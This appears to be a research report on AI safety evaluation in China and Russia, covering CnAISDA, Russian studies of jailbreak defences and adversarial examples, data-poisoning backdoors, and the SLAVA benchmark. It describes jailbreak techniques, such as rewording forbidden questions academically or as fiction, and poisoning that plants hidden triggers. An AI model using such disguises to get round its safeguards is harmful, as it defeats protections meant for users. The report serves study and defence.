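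The centre plans to test six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated methods with human oversight. One of these methods, fuzzing, sends a system large numbers of varied or malformed inputs to find failures. Fuzzing suits jailbreak testing because a filter that blocks one version of a request may miss another. It suits value alignment less well because someone still has to judge the answers to the thousands of moral dilemmas a program can generate.

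The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The internet regulator's generative AI standards also list 31 main risks. If the centre is using the same list, the benchmark will largely measure whether a model complies with existing Chinese rules. That would help companies prepare to file their models with the regulator, but it would add less to CAICT's existing tests than the notice suggests.

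### Does China have an AI safety institute?

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Elmgren and Guest divided the work of these institutes into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation, and found several government-linked Chinese bodies that did the same kinds of work. They recommended CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab as partners for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a policy institute at Tsinghua for international cooperation.

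For some months in 2024, several groups competed to become China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. An official body followed in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched at the Paris AI Action Summit and described itself as that counterpart. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing academy. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and describes a network rather than an association.

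*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as representing China in international discussions, but finds few signs that it will test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. CnAISDA's leaders have credibly claimed the government's support, though the exact relationship is unclear. The government may have backed it mainly to have a seat in international talks.

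CnAISDA's network structure is a weaker objection to calling it an AI safety institute, since Canada, France and India also divided the work among existing organisations and are still considered to have institutes. CnAISDA concentrates on catastrophic risks, and in that respect it is closer to the original British and American institutes than the French and Indian bodies are. Several of its leading figures have warned about these risks for years. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

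Others judge CnAISDA by what companies do. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it reissued the safety pledge that 17 companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from the reissued pledge. None of the Chinese companies that signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had kept it, though compliance was also uneven among companies elsewhere.

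Much of the disagreement is about what an institute is for. Foreign officials can invite CnAISDA to a meeting on catastrophic risks, but foreign testers who want to compare results have to go to its members, and Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of those members' evaluations sometimes unclear. If "counterpart" means a public body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, CAICT comes closest in its official standing and Shanghai AI Lab in its choice of tests, but neither fully fills that role. CAICT's 2026 round depends on companies registering, and Shanghai AI Lab develops AI itself, so it has an interest in how the industry's models perform.

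Zhou's idea of mutual recognition would require them to disclose more, because a British tester could hardly recognise a grade of "medium risk" without knowing which model received it and how CAICT scored the answers. On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA organised a closed-door discussion of evaluation, standards and cooperation at the World AI Conference, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

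## Adversarial-attack and jailbreak research in Russian journals

Russian journals publish experiments on jailbreaks as well as surveys of adversarial examples. The jailbreak articles are recent and mostly short. The long surveys cover image recognition and industrial systems, where researchers have a decade of results to review.

### The main journals

Five journals publish much of this work. The table is based on a few recent articles, so it is only a rough guide to what each journal tends to publish.

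| Journal | Subject of its articles on attacks | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| *Proceedings of the Institute for System Programming* | Language models | Short experiments |
| *Informatics and Automation* | Power grids and other infrastructure | Surveys and experiments |
| *Computer Optics* | Image recognition | Surveys |
| *Scientific and Technical Journal of Information Technologies, Mechanics and Optics* (ITMO University) | Image recognition, and language models as security tools | Surveys and experiments |
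| *International Journal of Open Information Technologies* | Image recognition and prompt injection | Surveys and testing tools |

*Voprosy Kiberbezopasnosti* ("Cybersecurity Issues") covers information security in general. A web search that included the journal's name found no articles from it on attacks against AI, but the search engine may have missed some.

### A defence against reworded questions

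A language model that refuses a forbidden question may answer it when someone rewords it in an academic style. For instance, a pupil who can't get the model in a children's reading app to swear might ask it which insults are best attested among eighteenth-century sailors. Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov (2025), in *Developing a defence for large language models against adversarial attacks*, retrained a model to resist this kind of jailbreak.

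In the Russian article's title, "based on paraphrasing in a black-box scenario" describes the attack, but the phrase is easy to misread in both languages as a description of the defence. Some defences do paraphrase incoming text, including the "text laundering" that Jiang and several co-authors developed in China. "Black-box" refers to the attacker's access to the model. The defender needs full access because the defence changes the model's internal parameters.

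The researchers first built a set of training examples:

1. They took harmful questions from RedEval-HarmfulQA, a public dataset, along with a preferred answer to each.
2. A language model reworded each question.
3. A second model, the target, answered the reworded version.
4. A third model judged whether the attack had succeeded.
5. The researchers stored the reworded question with the original preferred answer and the target's new answer, which served as the example of what not to write.

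The researchers produced 8,623 examples and tested them on ten 2024 models from Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba. The seven Llama and Qwen models were vulnerable, and the three Claude models resisted.

They then trained two copies of Llama 2-7b, a small Meta model from 2023 that had already had safety training. One copy went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method with a separate reward model that Ji and colleagues describe. The other went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In its usual form, DPO minimises the average of

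−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where x is the reworded question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the harmful one. As in Ji and colleagues' formula, π and π₀ are the probabilities of an answer now and before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability than the harmful one. The formula printed in the article lacks y⁺ in its first term, presumably by mistake.

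| Model | Attack success rate | Average score on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2-7b | 70% | 0.31 |
| After DPO | 39% | 0.40 |
| After RLHF | 24% | 0.38 |

Alekseevskaia and colleagues concluded that RLHF protects better, while DPO better preserves text quality. RLHF leads by 15 percentage points on protection and DPO leads only slightly on quality, so RLHF looks like the better choice on these figures.

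The attack success rates may be too low, though, because they come from the same collection of reworded questions that supplied the training data, and the article mentions no questions set aside for testing. A model can learn to refuse particular questions without learning to recognise the rewording. The researchers may have set some questions aside without reporting it, but the article does not establish how well the defence would work on new ones.

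### The cost to ordinary answers

The two retrained copies scored higher than the original model in 25 of their 26 benchmark results, although safety training often makes a model somewhat less capable. The exception was BBQ, a test of social bias, where the score fell very slightly after RLHF. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 0.26 to 0.41 after DPO.

Examples of harmful questions seem unlikely to teach a model that much about exam subjects. Several of the original scores are close to what guessing would produce, which suggests another explanation for the rise. Guessing gives 0.25 on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 0.50 on Winogrande, which has two. The original model scored 0.501 on Winogrande. It may have known more but failed to give its answers in the form the testing software expected. Extra training could have fixed the form without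 adding knowledge, in which case the rise in scores might hide a real loss of ability.

The benchmarks also don't measure this defence's most likely drawback. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions in academic language may start refusing harmless ones too, such as a student's question about how a banned pesticide damages nerves. To measure this, the researchers would need to count how many harmless questions in the same style the model refuses.

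### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knew about this training could disguise the question differently, for instance as fiction instead of scholarship. They could also use a different model to reword it, or run an automated search that keeps adjusting the text until the retrained model answers. In *HAMSA*, Krylov, Vagizov and colleagues (2025) tested small models with an automated search of this general kind, using English and Arabic prompts. Alekseevskaia and colleagues did not test any attacker who adapts.

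The defence has an advantage because models do the rewording, answering and judging, so a developer who notices a new disguise can generate thousands of examples of it and retrain the model. But the developer would still be reacting to each disguise after it appeared, and each round of training could make the model refuse more honest questions.

The project began a year earlier with *Development of a red-teaming dataset for defending large language models against attacks* (Alekseevskaia, Arkhipenko and Turdakov, 2024), which collected malicious prompts for later use in alignment and tried them on then-current models. The 2025 article added the training but does not list the 2024 article in its references.

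### Why image classifiers are still easy to fool

Training on examples of an attack is an old idea in image recognition, and the results there suggest what to expect from it with language models. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025), published in *Computer Optics*, examines why, after ten years of research, nobody could build a classifier that adversarial examples do not fool. Two of the authors' three affiliations are academic, and the third is Smart Engines, which makes document-recognition software.

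They illustrated the problem with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It correctly labelled a photograph of a goldfish with 65.6 percent confidence. They then altered the photograph, changing no colour value by more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the classifier labelled it a spider web with 99.9 percent confidence. Another method, which makes smooth, natural-looking changes, failed, lowering the classifier's confidence in the goldfish only to 56 percent.

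Trusov and colleagues divide defences into heuristic and certified. Heuristic defences, such as adding noise to an image or training on altered images, tend to work against particular attacks, and they can make a classifier worse on normal images. An attacker who knows how a system cleans its input can usually get round it, as the American researchers Carlini and Wagner showed. Certified defences rest on proofs that cover only small changes, measured in a way fixed beforehand. An attacker can use a generative model to make a natural-looking image that lies well outside those limits. The proofs also take a lot of computation and are hard to obtain for large networks.

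*A new method for countering evasion adversarial attacks on information systems* (Vorobeva, Matuzko and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at ITMO University in St Petersburg that compared defences against six methods of altering images. The researchers measured how often a classifier labelled the altered images correctly.

| Defence | Average accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
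| JPEG compression | 0.37 |
| Defensive distillation (training on another network's outputs) | 0.44 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.58 |
| Total variance minimisation (removing fine variation) | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.79 |
| Feature squeezing (reducing detail, such as the number of colours) | 0.88 |
| Adversarial training, JPEG compression and feature squeezing together | 0.94 |

The classifier was trained on three of the six attack methods and tested on all six. With the combined defence, its accuracy averaged 0.99 on the three methods used in training and 0.90 on the three new ones. Two of the new methods barely reduced accuracy, but the third, which changes a few pixels heavily instead of many pixels slightly, lowered it to 0.73.

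This is a better design than testing on the training examples. A developer could test the defence against reworded questions in a similar way, by training a model on academic rewording and testing it on fiction. But all six methods that Vorobeva and colleagues used are general-purpose. An attacker who knew that the system compressed its images could look for changes that survive compression, so 0.94 is probably too optimistic against such an attacker. Feature squeezing alone reached 0.88, so the other two parts of the defence added only 0.06.

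### What Trusov and colleagues blame

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Trusov and colleagues describe one early theory that networks are too non-linear and another that they are too linear. They instead ask whether the cause is the network as a type of model, the data or the training.

Trusov and colleagues begin with George Cybenko's 1989 theorem that, for any continuous function and any tolerance ε, there is a simple network whose output stays within ε of the function everywhere. People still see a goldfish in the altered photograph, so at least one way of labelling images withstands adversarial examples, and in theory a network could imitate it. Trusov and colleagues therefore rule out the network itself as the cause. They find that data sets are representative but far too small. The remaining factor is the training algorithm, which does not give the network the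 background knowledge that people have. For example, people rely on an object's shape, while common image networks rely more on its texture.

The step that rules out the network as the cause is weak. Labels are not continuous, since they jump from "goldfish" to "spider web" with nothing in between. For functions that sort inputs into classes, Cybenko's theorem allows the network to be wrong on a small share of possible inputs. Adversarial examples may fall within that share, so a network could satisfy the theorem and still be easy to fool. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any training method could find the right network, or that it would be practical to run.

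Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem, however. They cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple case, a classifier needs far more data to resist small changes to images than to classify normal ones well. If nobody can collect that much data, developers have to supply the missing knowledge in some other way. The same may be true of reworded questions. An expert sees at once that the plain and academic versions are requests for the same thing, but 8,623 examples may not be enough to teach a model to recognize this.

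Trusov and colleagues also object to calling adversarial examples "attacks". They argue that an adversarial example exploits a flaw already in the network, without damaging the network or changing how it treats other images. They would reserve "attack on a neural network" for cases such as poisoned training data, where someone creates the flaw. This usefully places responsibility on the developer. But exploiting an existing flaw is still an attack on the system that relies on the network, and most people who worry about adversarial examples are worried about that system.

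Their other reason is that criminals seldom use such methods. They cite research by Apruzzese, which found that people trying to get a fake banking page past a detector just blur the logo or swap a few letters. Most have little time and little information about the system. Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor measure of the danger for image recognition. This argument is much weaker for language models, because a jailbreak may require only ordinary typing.

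The ITMO journal published an earlier Russian-language survey on a similar topic, *Attacks based on malicious perturbations on image processing systems and defense methods* (Esipov, Buchaev and colleagues, 2023). It classifies attacks on image systems, describes the weaknesses of each defence and proposes practical ways to detect and remove harmful changes.

### Attacks on power grids

Electricity companies use machine learning to forecast demand, detect power theft and identify faults. *Analysis of modern research on protection against adversarial attacks in energy systems* (Kotenko, Saenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Informatics and Automation*, reviews how these systems could be attacked. In its main scenario, an attacker tampers with a fault classifier's training data or with the measurements it receives. The classifier then mislabels a fault, the operators look for the wrong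 cause, and one failure may lead to others. The 59-page article is in English, and one of its six authors works at Harbin Engineering University in China.

Kotenko and colleagues surveyed 30 earlier reviews, as well as individual studies of energy systems. Every review classified attacks differently, so the team proposed a general eight-feature scheme, in which the most important feature is how much the attacker knows about the system. They used it to classify 31 attacks and used a similar six-feature scheme to classify 17 defences.

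They also sorted the attacks by "popularity", based on how common each attack's features are among the 31. A popular attack is therefore typical of the set, but criminals may never use it. The grouping helps an engineer see which attacks a general defence might catch, but it doesn't show which ones a power company is likely to face.

Several of the defences have a setting that trades off protection against normal performance. Weight clipping, for example, keeps each of a model's weights between −c and c to limit the influence of any single input. Clipping gives little protection if c is too large and worsens the model's normal performance if c is too small.

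The trade-off is especially awkward in a power grid, because a rare measurement may be the most important one. Kotenko and colleagues give the example of a 5,000-volt reading, which a defence may flag as an intrusion merely because such readings are rare in the model's data. Median filtering, one of their 17 defences, replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They describe it for images, but suppose an engineer applied it to five successive voltage readings of 230, 231, 5,000, 230 and 229. The filter would replace the 5,000 with the middle value, 230, whether the spike came from an attacker or from lightning.

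They consider the most effective approaches for energy systems to be noise reduction, compression and "neural cleansing" of the input. They report that a well-tuned combination of these almost completely removed the effect of three popular attacks in preliminary experiments. The combination resembles the one that worked for Vorobeva and colleagues, and is likewise weak against an attacker who knows about it.

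The journal also publishes experiments on grids. *Использование цифрового двойника для обнаружения киберугроз* (2026) ("Using a Digital Twin to Detect Cyber Threats") describes a system tested on a software copy of a grid, because tests on real equipment would be too dangerous. The system uses AI to protect the grid, so the paper probably falls outside Georgetown's definition of AI safety, although the survey by Kotenko and colleagues fits that definition.

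### Surveys and experiments

At least five of seven Russian journal articles on jailbreaks or prompt injection offer a new data set, test or tool, including the two from the Institute for System Programming and the one by Krylov and colleagues. This fits the prediction that Russian journals should contain a larger share of experiments than Chinese ones, because Russian degree rules reward new methods more than surveys. *Adversarial testing of large language models*, in the *International Journal of Open Information Technologies*, presents a system that automatically checks applications for prompt injection. *Analysis of the impact of prompt obfuscation*, by Krohin and Gusev, examines whether disguised wording makes it harder for language models to detect injections.

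In China, by contrast, surveys of jailbreaks are easy to find, but experiments in Chinese are not. The comparison is only suggestive, because seven articles from a few web searches are not a representative sample. Three of the four articles on images and energy by Trusov, Esipov, Vorobeva, Kotenko and their colleagues are surveys, which also goes against the prediction. The age of the field may explain this better than the degree rules, because ten years of work on images has produced more to summarise.

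A few supervisors appear repeatedly in this research. Turdakov co-wrote both articles from the Institute for System Programming, and his two co-authors on the later one work at the institute's trusted AI centre. At Moscow State University, Dmitry Namiot has written about prompt injection and red-teaming. He also supervised a candidate's dissertation, *Разработка методов оценки и повышения устойчивости больших языковых моделей* ("Methods for Assessing and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models") (Maloyan, 2026). If one of these groups moved to another subject, the number of Russian articles on jailbreaks might fall noticeably.

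General journals also publish on the subject, sometimes sooner. *Securing the Future* (Gonchar, 2023) reviewed jailbreaks and other weaknesses of language models in the online journal *Universum* in December, five months before the first of the eight Chinese surveys. *Prompt injection*, in a linguistics journal, treats such attacks as a problem of language. *Искусственный интеллект в информационной безопасности* ("Artificial Intelligence in Information Security"; Azyava and Kiselev, 2026) is a broad overview in a Novosibirsk university journal. These articles suggest wide interest, but the specialist journals provide more informative evidence.

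Publication in a specialist journal still does not guarantee a sound test, as the missing test set in the jailbreak defence shows. The authors' seniority is not much of a guide either. Krohin and Gusev are students, but the defence's three authors also included a student and a postgraduate.

*Большие языковые модели в информационной безопасности и тестировании на проникновение* ("Large Language Models in Information Security and Penetration Testing"; Konev and Payusova, 2025) reviews 50 works from January 2023 to March 2024. It lists protecting against jailbreaks and preventing hallucinations among the areas where the technology most needs to develop.

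Russian researchers, like Chinese ones, mostly cite work in English. All 36 references in the 2025 paper on jailbreak defence are in English, and 25 of them are preprints. Only one of the 84 references in the survey by Esipov and colleagues is in Russian.

The articles themselves may be in English or Russian. Trusov, Vorobeva, Kotenko and their colleagues all wrote in English for Russian journals. The jailbreak defence paper is in Russian with an English abstract, which does not give success rates, name the retrained model or mention that the test set is missing.

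### Alignment in Russian

The usual Russian word for alignment is выравнивание (*vyravnivanie*), which ordinarily means levelling or evening out. Alekseevskaia and colleagues list it as a keyword and use it for training methods such as RLHF. Philosophers use it for the wider problem of giving AI the right values.

A web search for the word together with the Russian for "large language models", "human values", "article" and "journal" found little. The results included SLAVA, a test of models' political knowledge and values by Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025), and a philosophy article. A single search cannot establish how much Russian work exists, and authors do not all use the same word. For example, the title of *Проблема ориентации искусственного интеллекта на человеческие ценности (AI value alignment)*, an article on the sociology of morality, uses "orienting" AI towards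 human values and adds the English term in brackets.

The philosophy article, *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта* ("Metaethical Foundations of AI Alignment"), is by Snetkov (2025), who teaches at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. He begins by criticising two well-known English-language proposals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that AI should learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Snetkov objects that behaviour is a poor guide to the thinking behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that AI should follow what humanity would want after reflection. Snetkov doubts that all of humanity would agree even then, and points out that some people might find the result unacceptable.

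He also argues that developers cannot avoid the problem by making AI neutral, because choosing neutrality is itself a moral choice. For example, if the tutoring model helps every pupil who asks, including those who want finished homework, its developer has already taken a position on cheating.

Snetkov adds what he calls the "metaproblem of alignment", which is that people do not always expect a machine to follow the same moral rules as a person. He cites a 2015 study in which people's judgment of sacrificing one person to save four depended on whether a human or a machine made the decision. A system that copied human morality perfectly might therefore still seem immoral to people. Yi and Xie's definition of alignment, which compares a model's answers with human ones, would not account for this.

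He argues less successfully that an AI with its own final goals would have moral values, because final goals rest on moral values. He himself describes a counterexample, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which has the final goal of turning everything into paper clips but no moral values. He also quotes Bostrom's argument, which Xiong used too, that intelligence and goals are independent.

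Snetkov turns to metaethics, the study of what morality is, to choose values for AI. He suggests that researchers could survey people's moral intuitions or use neuroscience to look for moral facts in human nature. The first approach faces the problem that people disagree about values, which Xia, the Beijing philosopher, raised as an objection to alignment. The second faces an old philosophical objection. Neuroscience may explain why people care more about their relatives than about strangers, but it cannot settle whether an AI should do the same.

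## Russian institutes and the trusted AI programme

Irina Alekseevskaia, first author on the Russian jailbreak defence paper, is a programmer at the Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Moscow. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, opened the centre in 2021 under a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", with support from the economy ministry.

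The centre's 2022 programme paper has twenty authors from eight institutions. Besides the host, these included Moscow State University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), the Higher School of Economics, the technical university Skoltech and the research institute AIRI. The English abstract of Turdakov and colleagues wrongly names the Institute for Systems Analysis, one of the partners, as the host.

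Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS* lists 162 people and 548 publications, though many of the publications are probably unrelated to trusted AI. In his slides *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* (2025) ("Secure Development of AI Technologies"), Vartan Padaryan, who heads a laboratory at the institute, counted just over 70 papers on the subject in leading journals and conferences by early 2025.

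### From software bugs to model weights

The institute had been building tools for secure software since 2002, and its director, Arutyun Avetisyan, presents trusted AI as the next stage of that work. In *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2024) ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence"), he begins with ordinary bugs such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. It went unnoticed for two years, by which time half a million websites were vulnerable. Firewalls and antivirus programs do not remove such bugs, so security engineers began looking for them while writing the software. Microsoft published a procedure for this in 2004, and Russia adopted a national standard in 2016.

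These methods work on only part of an AI system. They can check the frameworks developers use to build models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, because these are large libraries of ordinary code. But a model's behaviour depends mostly on the parameters it learns from data. If an image classifier labels a goldfish as a spider web, a code analyser can't trace the mistake to a line of code, as it can when a program reads too far into memory.

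Avetisyan concluded that AI needed new tools, but the aim stayed much the same. In a footnote to his January 2025 slides, he equates "trustedness" in this context with безопасность, the word for both safety and security. Russia's national AI strategy has used a wider definition since February 2024. It defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet safety standards, follow principles such as non-discrimination, and cannot harm people or damage the interests of society and the state. No tool could certify all of that, and Padaryan accepts that cybersecurity is only part of it.

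### What the centre planned and what it delivered

Turdakov and colleagues set out four lines of work in 2022. The centre would make secure versions of the main frameworks, develop tools against threats specific to AI, create benchmarks for trustworthiness, and put everything on a cloud platform.

The researchers started with the frameworks, testing them with malformed inputs (fuzzing) and static analysis, which examines code without running it. They found 20 errors in PyTorch and nine in TensorFlow, reported them to the developers and collected the fixes in their own versions of both frameworks. By 2025 a state customer was trying out both versions, and the PyTorch-based one had passed state trials as part of a larger product.

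The work on adversarial examples was more theoretical. Researchers at Skoltech found a way to bound the probability that a model fails when someone alters its input at random. Suppose Z measures how far an alteration moves the model's output, and the label cannot change while Z is below t. The Chernoff–Cramér bound they relied on states that, for any λ > 0,

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(λZ)] / exp(λt)

If the right-hand side is 0.001 for some λ, at most one random alteration in a thousand can change the label. This bound is useful against bad weather or a dirty lens, but an attacker will look for an alteration that changes the label rather than choose one at random.

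Turdakov and colleagues also pointed out that a classifier can easily be robust if it doesn't have to be accurate. If it labels every picture "goldfish", for example, altering a picture will never change the label. They therefore wanted benchmarks that tested robustness together with accuracy and speed.

| Planned in 2022 | Position by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure frameworks | Available, and on trial with a state customer by early 2025 |
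| Tools against adversarial examples | Test and defences added to the platform |
| Tools against poisoned data | Test added, defences still to come |
| Benchmarks | SLAVA, now part of a larger testing system |
| Cloud platform | Handles images, video, tables and time series; text classification still to come |

Progress is hardest to establish for poisoned data, which can plant a backdoor in a model. If someone adds a small mark to a few training photographs of dogs and labels them "fish", the model may pass normal tests but call any dog with the mark a fish. Avetisyan describes two kinds of defence. One removes neurons that clean data rarely activates, since these probably respond to the mark. The other finds the mark, cuts it out and uses a generative model to repair the picture.

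In December 2024 Avetisyan said that the institute had created tools against poisoning, according to the news report *Новые инструменты защиты от «отравления» баз данных* ("New Tools against 'Poisoning' of Databases"). Padaryan's slides from May 2025 described a tool to detect poisoning as still in development. A roadmap in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing Secure Software That Implements AI", 2026), by Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, shows a finished test for vulnerability to poisoning but no finished defences. Perhaps the 2024 tools were research prototypes and the roadmap covers versions that outsiders can use. If so, companies still lacked a version they could use to clean their training data in May 2026.

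The centre was also late to language models. In May 2025 Padaryan recommended foreign open-source programs for testing resistance to jailbreaks. He listed replacements that the institute was developing for many other foreign tools, but none for these. By 2026 the centre and RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains civil servants, had built a testing system called GRACE-LLM. It generates questions in ten languages, rewords them in more than ten ways without changing the meaning, and can test over 50 models. The rewording could be useful in safety tests, given the centre's research on reworded jailbreaks.

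### SLAVA's questions and scoring

GRACE-LLM includes an older test, SLAVA, which the same two institutions published in 2025. Chetvergov and colleagues assembled about 14,000 questions in Russian on history, social studies, geography and political science. More than 88 percent came from public question banks for the Unified State Exam, which Russian pupils take at the end of school, and specialists wrote the rest.

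Experts also graded each question from 1 to 3 for "provocativeness", or how sensitive its topic is. A level 1 question asks which of four novels dates from the 1920s or 1930s (the answer is Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita*). A level 2 question asks how social inequality appears in traditional societies. A level 3 question asks which states had imposed the most sanctions on Russia by 2024. Its four answer choices are pairs, including the EU countries with the United States, and Belarus with China.

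The scoring depends on the type of question. For matching, ordering and multiple-answer questions, the score is the average of three checks, each worth 0 or 1:

- E: the model's answer is exactly the correct one.
- C: the correct answer appears somewhere in the model's text.
- P: the model's answer differs from the correct one by at most one character.

One sample question asks the model to match four Soviet events to five dates, and the correct answer is 4513.

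| Model's answer | E | C | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4513 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The answer is 4513 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4512 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The second model gives all four dates correctly and the third gives 1977 as the end of the Soviet Union, but they get the same score. Scoring is even stricter for questions with one correct option, because only the first check applies and a correct answer in a full sentence scores zero. The score for open questions combines the first check with a measure of spelling similarity. Chetvergov and colleagues knew that format mattered, so they tried four kinds of prompt on 300 questions and chose the one with an instruction to answer as briefly as possible.

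### Which models did well

They tested 24 models in late 2024, including Russian models from Sber and Yandex and open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. They did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini. The table gives some of the results on a scale of 0 to 100. The three columns average the answers by subject, by provocativeness and by type of question, and the last column is the official ranking.

| Model | By subject | By provocativeness | Official score |
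|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | 58.78 | 53.51 | 52.39 |
| GigaChat Pro (Sber) | 61.02 | 57.60 | 48.43 |
| YandexGPT Pro | 57.81 | 52.75 | 40.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 54.23 | 46.13 | 34.88 |
| Random answers | 20.01 | 17.49 | 11.60 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 20.52 | 16.81 | 8.68 |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 9.84 | 8.07 | 3.81 |

Chetvergov and colleagues emphasised that a Chinese model, Qwen, had done best on questions tied to Russian identity. It leads only on the official score, which weights each question type equally. GigaChat Pro leads in the other two columns. The Russian companies' filters may also have blocked up to 5 percent of the questions. If GigaChat Pro had done as well on those as on the others, its official score would be at most 51.0 (48.43 / 0.95), still slightly behind Qwen's.

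Ten of the 24 models scored below random guessing, and Gemma 2 27B scored a quarter of what the smaller Gemma 2 model did. A model with no knowledge of Russian history should score about the same as chance, so gaps in knowledge can't explain these results, but answers in the wrong format could. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of those models' knowledge of Russia.

The scores are also out of date. AI Alliance (2026), a Russian industry group that runs a different set of tests, reported in September that leading models now match or exceed people on several of its older tests. SLAVA has no human score for comparison, though its developers planned to add one.

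### Knowledge or conformity?

A country has good reason to test models on its own history and culture. Yandex's report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) argues that translating English tests into Russian is not enough, because the facts users need differ between countries. The company therefore wrote its own tests. Andrey Neznamov of Sber gave an example from Russian cooking at a Moscow forum in May 2026, reported in *Пакт о доверИИ* (2026) ("A Pact on Trust"). He said Western models cannot tell "herring under a fur coat", a layered salad, from "herring in a fur coat", which is not a real dish.

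Chetvergov and colleagues also hope that SLAVA will contribute to "ideological sovereignty". They complain that other tests avoid sensitive topics on which Russia has "well-established positions". The institute's 2026 slides describe SLAVA's sources as official and close to the Russian state's position. A critic could fairly object that such a test rewards models for agreeing with the government.

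The published sample questions only partly support the objection. The question about sanctions is sensitive, but a historian in Warsaw or Washington would give the same answer. Another question asks for the order of three events, including the "joining" of left-bank Ukraine to Russia. The order is not in dispute, though a Ukrainian historian might well object to the word "joining". But Chetvergov and colleagues define level 3 as questions on which people hold radically opposed views and which may call for a personal opinion, and marking such an opinion against a single answer key measures agreement with that key.

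They could resolve much of this by reporting two scores, one for questions on which Russian and foreign textbooks agree and one for the rest. The distinction will matter more as models improve, because once every leading model correctly answers the undisputed questions, such as when the Soviet Union ended, the disputed ones will determine the ranking.

*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports on a test that is nearly the opposite of SLAVA. The state-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model could do well on both tests by getting dates right and declining to take sides, except on questions where SLAVA's answer key requires a side.

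Tests of this kind may soon have legal force in Russia. On 8 July 2026 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on "sovereign" and "national" AI models, as the legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) ("Duma Passes Law on Sovereign and National AI Models"). To qualify, a model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The government may require some users to choose only qualifying models. These provisions were due to take effect in March 2027. RAPSI does not name a test for values, but SLAVA would be an obvious candidate.

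### The other producers

The trusted AI centre does not cover the whole field, and several of its partners also do their own research.

| Institution | Part in the research |
|---|---|
| AIRI, Moscow | Co-wrote the 2022 programme paper; general AI research |
| Moscow State University | Co-wrote the programme paper; Dmitry Namiot's work on red-teaming and trust |
| MIPT | Co-wrote the programme paper; optimisation methods that tolerate malicious interference |
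| ITMO University, St Petersburg | Defences for image classifiers |
| St Petersburg Federal Research Center | Attacks on energy systems; member of a national consortium on AI security |
| Sber and Yandex | Their own models and tests |

The economy ministry also supports 13 newer AI centres. Six work on applications such as transport and health care, and seven do basic research in areas including safety and trust, AI agents and "elements of strong AI", according to *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России* (2026) ("Coordinating the AI Research Agenda in Russia"), slides from the ministry's project office.

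Security companies have a larger role in Russian AI safety research than in that of most other countries. In 2024 the institute, the Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography formed a consortium on AI security, with support from the digital ministry. It has four working groups. The first, led by the security firm Positive Technologies, drafts regulations. The second tests AI systems, the third builds a register of trusted products, and the fourth, under Padaryan, covers secure development.

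### The regulator's part

The main regulator is the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets rules for protecting state information systems. Its order No. 117, in force since 1 March 2026, covers AI in those systems. Operators must protect models and training data and have statistical criteria for detecting unreliable answers.

Anton Basharin of Swordfish Security, who leads the consortium's testing group, presented a method for checking such systems in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("A Method for Testing the Security of AI Systems"). The method has 117 requirements, about 25 of which are key. The threats he considers critical include jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned data. He expects software to do 70 to 80 percent of the checking and people to do the rest.

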